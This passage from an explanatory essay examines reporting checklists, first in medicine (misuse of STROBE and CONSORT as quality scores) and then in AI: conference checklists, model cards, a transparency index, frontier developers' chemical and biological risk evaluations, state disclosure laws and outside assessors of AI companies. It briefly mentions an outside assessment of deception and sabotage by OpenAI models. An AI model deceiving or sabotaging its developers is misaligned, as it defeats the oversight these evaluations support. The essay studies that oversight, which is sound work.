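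Using a reporting guideline to grade other people's studies can do more direct damage. In the STROBE sample, 10 of the 19 systematic reviews used the guideline to assess the methodological quality of the studies they included. *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* warns that the checklist "is not an instrument to evaluate the quality of observational research".

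One of the ten reviews, on dengue fever, added questions about laboratory methods to STROBE, scored each study by the percentage of applicable items it addressed, and excluded those below 50%. But many STROBE items have nothing to do with bias. The first item, for example, is to name the study's design in the title or abstract, which can't make the results more accurate.

Two invented trials test the same drug for back pain in the same number of patients, who rate their pain from 0 to 100. In the first trial, the list of treatment assignments hung on the ward wall, everyone knew who was getting the drug, and the analysis left out patients who stopped taking the drug. Each of these flaws could make the drug look better than it is, but the paper discloses them all.

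In the second trial, a central telephone line gave out the assignments, the control group took an identical placebo, and neither patients nor staff knew who got the drug. The investigators calculated the sample size in advance and analysed every patient, but their paper is very short. The table shows both papers' scores on ten items adapted from CONSORT, with no credit for partial reporting.

| Item | Candid paper on the flawed trial | Score | Terse paper on the sound trial | Score |
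|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Identifies a randomised trial | 1 | Names only the drug and the condition | 0 |
| Background | Explains why the trial was needed | 1 | Explains why the trial was needed | 1 |
| Setting | Names the two hospitals | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| Sample size | No calculation; recruitment lasted a year | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| Sequence generation | A table of random numbers | 1 | A computer-generated list | 1 |
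| Allocation concealment | A list on the wall that recruiting doctors could see | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| Blinding | Nobody blinded | 1 | "Double-blind", without saying who | 0 |
| Exclusions from the analysis | 22 patients who stopped taking the drug | 1 | None | 1 |
| Harms | Questions at every visit; events in each group | 1 | "Well tolerated" | 0 |
| Funding | Nothing | 0 | The funder and its role | 1 |
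| **Total** | | **9 of 10** | | **4 of 10** |

Suppose the flawed trial found that the drug reduced pain by 12 points and the sound trial found a reduction of 2 points. A reviewer who gave the trials equal weight would estimate a reduction of 7 points. A reviewer who excluded papers scoring below 50%, as in the dengue review, would discard the sound trial and report 12. Weighting the trials by their scores would give (9 × 12 + 4 × 2) / 13, or about 8.9. Excluding or weighting trials by score moves the estimate toward the biased result because the score measures how much a paper discloses, not how well the investigators ran the trial.

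*Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials* (Jüni, Altman and Egger, 2001) describes two ways reviewers can misjudge a trial from its report. Reviewers who score only the reporting give full credit to a biased trial with a good report, while those who assume that any method missing from the paper was inadequate misclassify a good trial with a poor report. Under the second approach, "guilty until proved innocent", reviewers would rate the second back pain trial's concealment as no better than a list on the wall.

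Jüni and colleagues recommend judging the main safeguards separately. In the first back pain trial, a reviewer would mark concealment, blinding and the exclusions as sources of bias. In the second, the reviewer would accept the sequence and the analysis but record concealment as unclear, and could then ask the investigators about it. Separate judgements prevent a full description of the funding from making up for an exposed list of assignments, although they don't supply the missing information.

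### Twenty-five scales and 17 trials

Even scales designed to measure quality can give contradictory results. Jüni and colleagues describe a study that used each of 25 such scales to sort the same 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared standard heparin with a newer form, low-molecular-weight heparin, for preventing blood clots after surgery.

With six of the scales, the newer drug was better in the low-quality trials but made almost no difference in the high-quality ones. With seven others, it was better in the high-quality trials but not in the low-quality ones. The remaining 12 scales gave similar results for both groups. The relative risk of a clot in the high-quality trials ranged across the scales from 0.63, a substantial benefit, to 0.90. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have concluded that the newer drug was better or that it made almost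 no difference, depending on the scale.

The total scores were not significantly associated with the size of the effect, but one individual safeguard, blinding the people who assessed the outcome, was. Trials in which these assessors knew which drug the patient had received exaggerated the benefit of the newer drug by an average of 35% (95% confidence interval 1% to 57%). Allocation concealment and the handling of withdrawals showed no significant association, though 17 trials are too few to rule one out.

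Total scores can hide such patterns when a feature that matters counts for too little of the total, or when two features have opposite effects that cancel out. Even when the total is associated with the results, reviewers still have to find out which feature is responsible, so they might as well examine the features separately from the start.

### Arbitrary pass marks

Researchers who convert a reporting guideline into a grade also have to choose a pass mark. *Liquid Biopsy Biomarkers in Metastatic Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer Treated with Second-Generation Antiandrogens*, a review, assessed studies with three reporting checklists in a section headed "Quality Assessment". The reviewers were more careful than many, in that they described the result as reporting quality, acknowledged that the checklists are mainly for writing, and published the rating for every item. But no recommended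 threshold existed, so they chose 75%. For one checklist they set the minimum at 8 of 11 items, which is 73%.

Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object that the same paper can count as good in one study and inadequate in another because the studies use different thresholds. A paper that reports 75% of items passes at a threshold of 70% but fails at 80%. A guideline lists the minimum that authors should report, so the only threshold consistent with its purpose is 100%, which almost no paper reaches.

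Their other objection is that, as far as Logullo and colleagues know, the developers of reporting checklists have not tested them as measurement tools, because they were writing instructions for authors. The developers of a quality-of-life questionnaire, for example, would test whether it measures what it is supposed to measure and whether different people using it get consistent results. The objection also applies to studies that use checklists to measure completeness.

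da Costa and colleagues suggest that reviewers used STROBE to grade quality because they had no widely accepted tool for assessing observational studies. Lack of training doesn't seem to be the main cause. An epidemiology or public health department was among the authors' affiliations in 6 of the 13 articles that misused STROBE and 13 of the 26 that used it properly. However, none of the ten reviews that graded studies with STROBE was a Cochrane review.

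### Making the scores more consistent

Measuring completeness is a more defensible use of these checklists than measuring quality, and research on whether guidelines work depends on it. Mayo-Wilson points out that CONSORT's developers use their checklist to measure completeness, although they say it is not a tool for assessing the quality of trials. These positions are consistent as long as readers understand that an unsound trial can still score high if it is fully reported.

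Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, replied to critics of a study that had scored the abstracts of anaesthesia trials against a reporting checklist. Puljak conceded that nobody had validated the checklist for this purpose and that the total gave every item equal weight, but argued that publishing the results for each item alongside the total lets readers see what is missing. Publishing those results addresses the weighting, but not disagreement between assessors about whether an abstract reports an item. Puljak called for research to validate the checklists and for standard scoring rules.

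Logullo and colleagues recommend that developers publish a separate evaluation form with each guideline, as the developers of TRIPOD did, or at least warn researchers not to use the checklist for evaluation. Mayo-Wilson, writing in *The BMJ* to accompany CONSORT 2025, asks for objective criteria for every item. Assessors can easily tell whether a paper gives the allocation ratio (how many patients go to one group for each patient in the other), but CONSORT does not specify how much authors must write about the trial's background or setting. Explicit rules would help authors, editors and researchers, and make it easier to check manuscripts with AI.

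The criteria would need to break complex items into simple questions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports how well early-career researchers assessed extracts from trial reports during training for COBPeer, the CONSORT-based tool for peer reviewers. They were right about sequence generation 92% of the time and allocation concealment 78% of the time, but were right about blinding only 45% of the time and participant flow 32% of the time. An answer counted as correct only if the trainee judged every part of the item correctly, so items with many parts were probably harder. Separate questions would at least show which part caused the difficulty.

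Objective criteria could also encourage box-ticking, since authors can copy a standard phrase about sealed, opaque envelopes whether or not they used any. Rigid criteria may be a poor fit for some studies. *The STROBE guidelines and the Aristotelian mesotes curve*, a 2026 commentary, argues that strict adherence to STROBE is not always feasible or the best way to represent a study's findings.

Better criteria would make assessors more likely to agree that the two back pain papers deserve 9 and 4 out of 10, but the flawed trial would still score higher.

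## What checklists and disclosure indexes have done in AI research so far

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review whole papers much as journals do. Since 2019, several of the largest conferences have required authors to fill in a reporting checklist. Companies that build AI models also publish documents about them, which outside researchers score. A study of these efforts can examine the boxes authors ticked, the text of published documents, or the underlying work, such as whether the code produces the reported results. None of the studies below randomised papers or authors, and only a few have a comparison group.

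### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced three measures to improve reproducibility. It asked researchers to release the code for accepted papers, required a reproducibility checklist with every submission, and organised volunteers to try to reproduce published results. The checklist drew on the one the Nature journals use for life sciences articles. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the measures and what happened.

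Code sharing is the main outcome with an earlier figure for comparison.

| Conference | Policy on code | Submissions with code | Final papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and considered when choosing papers | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected with accepted papers on new algorithms, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

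The rise at NeurIPS is large, but the checklist probably explains little of it. ICML, another major machine learning conference, reached 67% a year before it adopted a version of the checklist. NeurIPS had also tried an early version on the final versions of its 2018 papers, so the baseline doesn't predate the checklist. The new code policies are a better explanation, though code sharing may have been rising anyway.

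The checklist answers were not always accurate. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions. The other claims may still have been true, since reviewers can overlook a file. For 36% of submissions, authors said that error bars, which show the uncertainty of a result, did not apply. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36% probably did contain experiments.

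On many of the checklist questions, submissions with a "yes" answer were accepted more often, and 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Neither result shows that the checklist improved anything, because careful authors may both tick more boxes and write better papers. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they had no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of the papers or the research.

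The volunteers examined the underlying work. They signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. But the volunteers chose which papers to reproduce, and most of their findings were too detailed to reduce to a single verdict.

Pineau and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. One explanation is that many of the papers were sound but left out details that only the authors could supply. Another is that authors who trusted their results were more willing to help.

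### Authors' answers at language-processing conferences

Conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, introduced their own checklist in 2020. Authors had to say whether their paper contained each item on the list, but they didn't have to include any of them. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

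The baseline was 50 papers from a 2018 conference that other researchers had checked by hand. Eight of ten items were more common after the checklist was introduced. However, the earlier figures come from reading the papers and the later ones from boxes that authors ticked, and authors tend to overstate what they have reported. For example, 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to their code. If reviewers could confirm only 71.5% of these claims, as at NeurIPS, the true figure would be about 33%. The change in method alone could therefore produce an apparent gain of 13 percentage points. A sample of 50 papers also has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way.

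Answers barely changed after that. The average difference across items between any two of the four conferences was at most 2.2 percentage points, so any early improvement had levelled off within about a year.

Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than expected from this trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some submitters ticked every box just to get through the form. Reviewers could see the answers, so this is some evidence that a completed checklist does not reassure them.

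The conferences didn't treat the items as requirements either. Among submissions that presented new data, nearly 1 in 11 neither shared the data nor described how the authors had collected it. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of these, compared with 39.4% of all submissions.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP did so in 2025, using a newer checklist that also covers ethics. Authors must name the relevant section of the paper when they answer "yes" and explain why when they answer "no". Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed all 3,214 published checklists in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*

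Many authors filled in the checklists carelessly. In the main track, they contradicted themselves in 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%), for example by saying they had used no data, code or models and then saying they had documented them. The abstract gives 6%, but the paper's counts support the higher figure. The form could prevent these errors by disabling questions that no longer apply.

About 45% of the explanations for "no" answers were empty or had at most ten words. Length is a crude measure of quality, though, because one explanation that Jinnath and Zhao give authors as a model has only eight words.

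They also found that 53% of authors did not report discussing potential risks of their work. Some of these authors may have answered "not applicable" because their studies, for example of grammar or translation, posed little danger.

The study records which boxes authors ticked and how long their explanations were, not whether the cited sections contain the information. Its only comparison is between the main track and Findings, a second track for papers with narrower contributions or less thorough evaluations. Authors answered "yes" to 57.8% of questions in the main track and 55.5% in Findings. Both groups had to complete the checklist, so the comparison can't show whether the checklist or its publication had any effect.

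### Checking the answers with AI

Language models could check whether a paper's text supports its author's checklist answers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tried this with volunteers preparing submissions to NeurIPS 2024. By then the conference's checklist had 15 questions, including some on ethics and social impact, and authors had to justify each answer. For each question, GPT-4 received the paper, the author's answer and the justification, then gave feedback that only the author could see.

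The volunteers submitted 184 papers, some more than once. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. But the tool recommended improvements on at least 8 of the 15 questions for every submission, and on 12 or more for over half of the submissions. So many warnings would make the serious ones hard to find. In 52 written comments on problems, 20 authors said the tool was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

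Much of the authors' effort went into the checklist. Fourteen said they would improve their checklist justifications, while six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing resources to the paper. When authors submitted the same paper again, over half of the justifications they changed more than doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues compared the two versions of the checklist but did not measure how much the papers improved, and they had no control group.

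They also showed that authors could get more favourable ratings without changing the paper, by having another AI system rewrite their justifications. A newer model might make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but any checker that relies on authors' own accounts gives them a reason to polish those accounts.

Running the code avoids some of this problem. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an AI agent, a program that can inspect files and run commands by itself, to audit 36 accepted papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Authors listed the command for producing each table or figure, the expected output, and anything that others could not reproduce. The agent checked the code, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise. Papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings, which is much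 stricter enforcement than at the other conferences described here.

The agent's checks succeeded for 48 of 133 results, though three of those 48 still needed clarification or repair. For 68 of the other 85, the auditors saw no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because the data were private or the experiment took too long to rerun. In all, reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and discrepancies between the code and the paper. The reviewers closed all 20 after the authors responded, although some results remained unverified.

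This audit measures the underlying work, and the before-and-after checks on each paper show which requests led to repairs. It has no comparison group of unaudited papers, but Dong and colleagues did rerun the agent on the ten papers with problems, using both completed and blank checklists. The authors' answers affected which code the agent examined and whether it requested changes. Using these answers could make the audit more efficient, but it could also let authors avoid a request by declaring a limitation in advance.

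Auditors also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues describe a separate project at ICML 2026 whose organisers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### Medical AI trials and model cards

CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT for trials of medical AI, has existed since 2020. Its developers argue in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* that some treatments need to be reported in more detail than the general checklist specifies. They also credit CONSORT with a "substantial positive impact" on trial reports, which is more than the comparisons between journals can establish.

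*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked published trial reports against CONSORT-AI. The reviewers waived one requirement that authors often missed, so the trials look more compliant than they would under the full guideline. To tell whether CONSORT-AI improved reporting, researchers would also need to score comparable trials from before it in the same way.

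Developers describe their models in model cards, short documents on topics such as intended uses, training data and test results. Many publish them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 of these cards. More than half had sections on intended use and training data, but about 30% of those sections were empty. Sections on ethical considerations and caveats were rare. Counting only headings would have missed the empty sections, just as counting ticked checklist boxes misses information left out of a paper.

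*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs or inner workings. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards and found that the most downloaded models had longer cards. Good documentation may attract users, or developers may write more about models that are already popular.

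All three surveys measure text, and none has a control group that could show whether model cards changed what developers disclose.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, its development and its use. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the third edition and summarise the first two.

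| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six | Only 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 |

The increase in 2024 came largely from the new way of gathering information. Companies could publish new information in their reports, and did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. This is some of the best evidence that the index itself led to disclosure, since the companies were responding to specific requests. But only 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been more willing to disclose than the others.

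The drop in 2025 is much harder to interpret. The researchers replaced 55 indicators with new ones, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and made some indicators stricter. For example, they no longer gave credit for a description of a model's capabilities as vague as "text generation". Comparing only companies that appeared in both editions removes the effect of the new companies but not of the new indicators. Among these companies, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2 to 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

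Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Their clearest evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Scoring the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators would show how much of the drop in the average score came from companies disclosing less rather than from the change in indicators.

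Scores also depend on how much a company engages with the researchers. When companies saw their initial scores in 2025, they clarified or added information, which raised the average by almost 10 points. Companies that prepared their own reports scored higher, but they may have been more open to begin with.

The index measures text, although several of its indicators ask whether outsiders could repeat the work. These are the 2025 results on evaluations:

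| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability evaluations | 2 |
| How much the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk evaluations made before release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk evaluations | 1 |
| Evaluations of how well the safeguards work | 3 |

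The overlap matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish high capability scores, but Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could expose companies to lawsuits.

### How frontier developers report their evaluations

The index shows whether a company disclosed an evaluation, but readers need more detail to judge the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks for information such as the number of questions, how the developers scored the answers, and how human experts performed. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

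*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two analysts scored the text independently before a group discussion, and the companies could comment on the results. McCaslin and Righetti were testing a standard they had helped to write.

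Each report described several tests. For its best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. Together, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, so developers could improve their reporting considerably by copying each other. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of how the developers had tried to get the model's best performance, or specific conditions under which the developers would abandon their conclusions.

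Such details can affect whether a new model appears better than an earlier one. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's creators published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have mentioned it, but it could have warned that the format might hide a difference.

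The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests than the model had.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit provides a baseline but can't show whether the standard works. The audit also covered only some of the most detailed reports available, because other developers had published too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

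In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, using a system that gathers information from existing databases and documents instead of asking developers to fill in another form. They found that 96.5% of combinations of a model, a test and a measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation, such as the prompt format or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

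The study also compared developers with third parties who had reported results for the same models and tests. Third parties' records contained 16.6% of these settings, and developers' records contained 0.0%. This gives the study a comparison group, but it measures database fields, which can be blank because the developer left out the setting or because the database failed to capture it. Some evaluation software also records settings automatically, which may favour third parties if they use it more often. The gap could therefore overstate how much less developers disclose.

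Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Unless organisations report the settings they used, readers can't tell whether they ran the test differently or one of them made a mistake.

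## What the medical record predicts for reports of AI evaluations

None of the studies of AI checklists randomised papers or companies, so medicine still offers the best evidence of how a checklist would affect reports of AI capability and safety tests. That evidence supports five predictions, some much more strongly than others.

| Prediction | Medical evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
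| A voluntary checklist will mostly raise items that are cheap to add and easy to see | Moderate | Costly items gain as many percentage points as cheap items that started at similar levels |
| General reminders will change little | Good | A randomised reminder raises the share of items reported by 10 points or more |
| Costly or unflattering items will lag | Moderate | Two years after a checklist arrives, reports contain these items as often as the others |
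| Complete reports will not guarantee valid tests | Strong | Results from the most complete reports hardly ever change when outsiders repeat the tests with more effort |
| Readers will treat published totals as grades | Weak | Fewer than one in ten documents that cite a total use it to judge safety or quality |

The cut-offs in the last column are judgement calls, but researchers should fix some cut-off before they look at the data.

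Authors can easily add some items after the work is over, as they did with animal husbandry in the ARRIVE trial and flow diagrams in *Radiology*. The equivalents for an AI evaluation would be the model version, test date and number of questions. Researchers would have to list the easy items in advance, because they may be tempted to call an item easy once its reporting has improved.

The prediction about reminders rests on randomised trials, which ruled out gains of more than about 10 points. AI conferences could repeat those trials with far greater precision. If papers' scores vary as much as those of the manuscripts in the WebCONSORT trial (a standard deviation of 20 points), 1,000 papers in each group would give a margin of error of about 1.8 points. A language model could score them all. Its errors would probably shrink a real difference between the groups, but they shouldn't create a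 false one if the model doesn't know which authors got the reminder.

Five items seem likely to lag in AI reports, for different reasons.

| Item | Why it may stay missing |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | Stating it takes one number, but repeating a long test costs computing time, and "one run" looks weak |
| Uncertainty | An interval may show that a new model is no better than the old one |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | A full account is long and may help competitors, while a weak effort undermines a claim that the model can't do something |
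| Failed attempts | Staff may not have recorded the prompts and runs they abandoned |
| Human baselines | Someone has to recruit and pay experts before the report is written |

Readers can sometimes work out missing information themselves. For example, if a report omits the confidence interval but states that a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, readers can estimate a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. But they can't tell from a published score how hard the developer tried to get the model to succeed.

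The medical evidence on items that remain poorly reported is mixed. Undisclosed changes to primary outcomes fit the prediction. Allocation concealment fits less well, since it is easy to describe and authors often supplied the description once an expert asked. If AI developers mostly misunderstand what an item requires, clearer wording could improve reporting and the prediction would be wrong. Someone with access to a developer's test logs could check whether the developer skipped a step or only failed to report it, as researchers in Copenhagen tried to do with trial protocols.

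The prediction about validity is too easy to confirm, since a single complete report of a bad test would confirm it. A stronger prediction is that completeness scores won't help predict which results will change when outsiders repeat the tests. The design flaws in adequately reported immunotherapy trials suggest that this is right. Checking this would also require repeating tests that were incompletely reported, which outsiders can't do without the developers' help.

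The evidence that people use reporting guidelines to grade studies comes mainly from a small sample of systematic reviews that cited STROBE. About half of them used it to judge the quality of studies. Like those reviewers, people who want to compare the safety of AI companies lack a widely accepted tool, and they may use the Foundation Model Transparency Index's score out of 100 instead. Researchers could test this prediction by collecting articles, policy papers and company statements that cite the index and recording what each one uses the score to argue.

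### How AI differs from medicine

The clearest gains in medicine came where an editor could hold up publication. A company publishes its own system card, a document about a model's capabilities and risks, without an editor who can send it back. A checklist should therefore improve system cards less than it improved articles in the Nature journals, unless a regulator or outside assessor takes the editor's place. Conference papers are more like medical journal articles because reviewers can reject them.

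But there are few developers, which makes it practical to give each one individual attention. If 13 companies each published four system cards a year, an expert working at the pace of the one at *BMJ Open* could check eight items in every card in about 75 hours. Checking every test in each card would take several times as long. Companies respond to specific requests, as the transparency index found when it showed them their initial scores.

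But with so few developers, any effect would be hard to measure. If researchers randomly gave a checklist to six of 13 companies, the difference between the two groups on an item that half the companies report would have a margin of error of about 55 percentage points either way. Scoring more tests from each company wouldn't help much, because one team's habits affect all of its reports. Researchers could therefore test the predictions about reminders and items that take little effort to report at conferences, but hardly at all among leading developers.

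Commercial stakes should widen the gap in reporting between flattering and unflattering items. In the latest transparency index, three times as many companies disclosed capability results as disclosed the results of pre-release risk evaluations. Drug companies also have reasons to play down harms, but they need a regulator's approval to sell a drug.

Confidentiality also makes reports less complete, but it affects some items more than others. A description of how staff got the best performance out of a model could help a competitor, while the number of runs or a confidence interval would help very little. If confidentiality is the main reason for the gaps, developers should report the number of runs and confidence intervals far more often than how they got the best performance. Confidentiality is a poor explanation if all three are equally rare.

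Automated checking could raise completeness more than anything else on this list. Journals have relied on general reminders partly because experts need hours to write specific requests, which software could now write for every report. None of the medical trials tested automated requests, so the prediction that reminders do little shouldn't be applied to them. Developers could still respond by polishing the text, and a program that reads only the report can't verify that the runs it describes took place.

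### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to publish reports about them. Most of the specific items required by California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) take little effort to report. Every developer of a frontier model, defined by the computing power used to train it, must publish a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

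The law doesn't mention runs, uncertainty, failed attempts or human baselines. A system card that contains the summaries is enough, and the law encourages but does not require disclosures that match the industry's best practices. Developers may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redaction as far as they can. Based on the medical evidence, we should expect developers to report release dates and intended uses almost completely, but to describe their tests about as fully as they do now.

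SB 53 does give the state's attorney general some power over content. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The ban on misleading statements also gives cautious lawyers a reason to cut details. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

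New York's RAISE Act requires the same transparency reports as California does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The stated aim of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is also more transparency. The main difference from California is an oversight office in New York's financial regulator. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If that power extends to the content of reports, the office could insist on specific items, as a journal editor does.

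New York's AI oversight office is still very small. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general has since set up a separate AI enforcement unit, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

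According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, which begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

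These auditors must report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, and its internal controls. The law does not require them to assess whether a test was a good measure of the risk. They could still check the developer's methods if it makes promises about them in its safety framework, because it must comply with that framework. For example, an auditor can check whether the developer ran every test five times if it promised to, but can check little if it promised only "appropriate testing". This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

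Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which would let researchers track what every large developer reports without reading each system card. The starting dates could also help show whether disclosure rules work without audits. If the rules do, the lagging items should become more common before 2028; otherwise, most of the improvement should come after the audits begin.

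### Outside assessors

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions.

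OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of deception and sabotage for a system card that OpenAI published in July 2026. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo and two other groups would work inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information.

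Assessors with this kind of access can judge whether a conclusion is sound, which no checklist does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The same risk report shows why access to the private version matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. An assessor scoring the public version could have given credit for the stated result without knowing that it omitted the company's doubts.

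Assessors can't make a company publish what they see. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier exercise with four developers, the redactions were unimportant to the conclusions except where noted. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about these redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the full report and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

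Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The lack of lasting authority is the most serious objection. The editors who improved medical articles could refuse to publish them, whereas METR's main leverage is its ability to disclose that redactions exist and whether its findings depend on them.

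| Enforcer | What they check | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Whether required documents exist and contain misleading statements | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's oversight office and attorney general | Much the same reports as in California | The office can make rules |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | Published findings; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
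| Outside assessors at Anthropic | Whether the company's conclusions are sound | Public disagreement, subject to redactions |

None of these arrangements has both an editor's power to require specific items and an assessor's ability to judge the test. Illinois comes closest, and its auditors could do more if the state told them which details of an evaluation to check.

### Applying eight items to one evaluation

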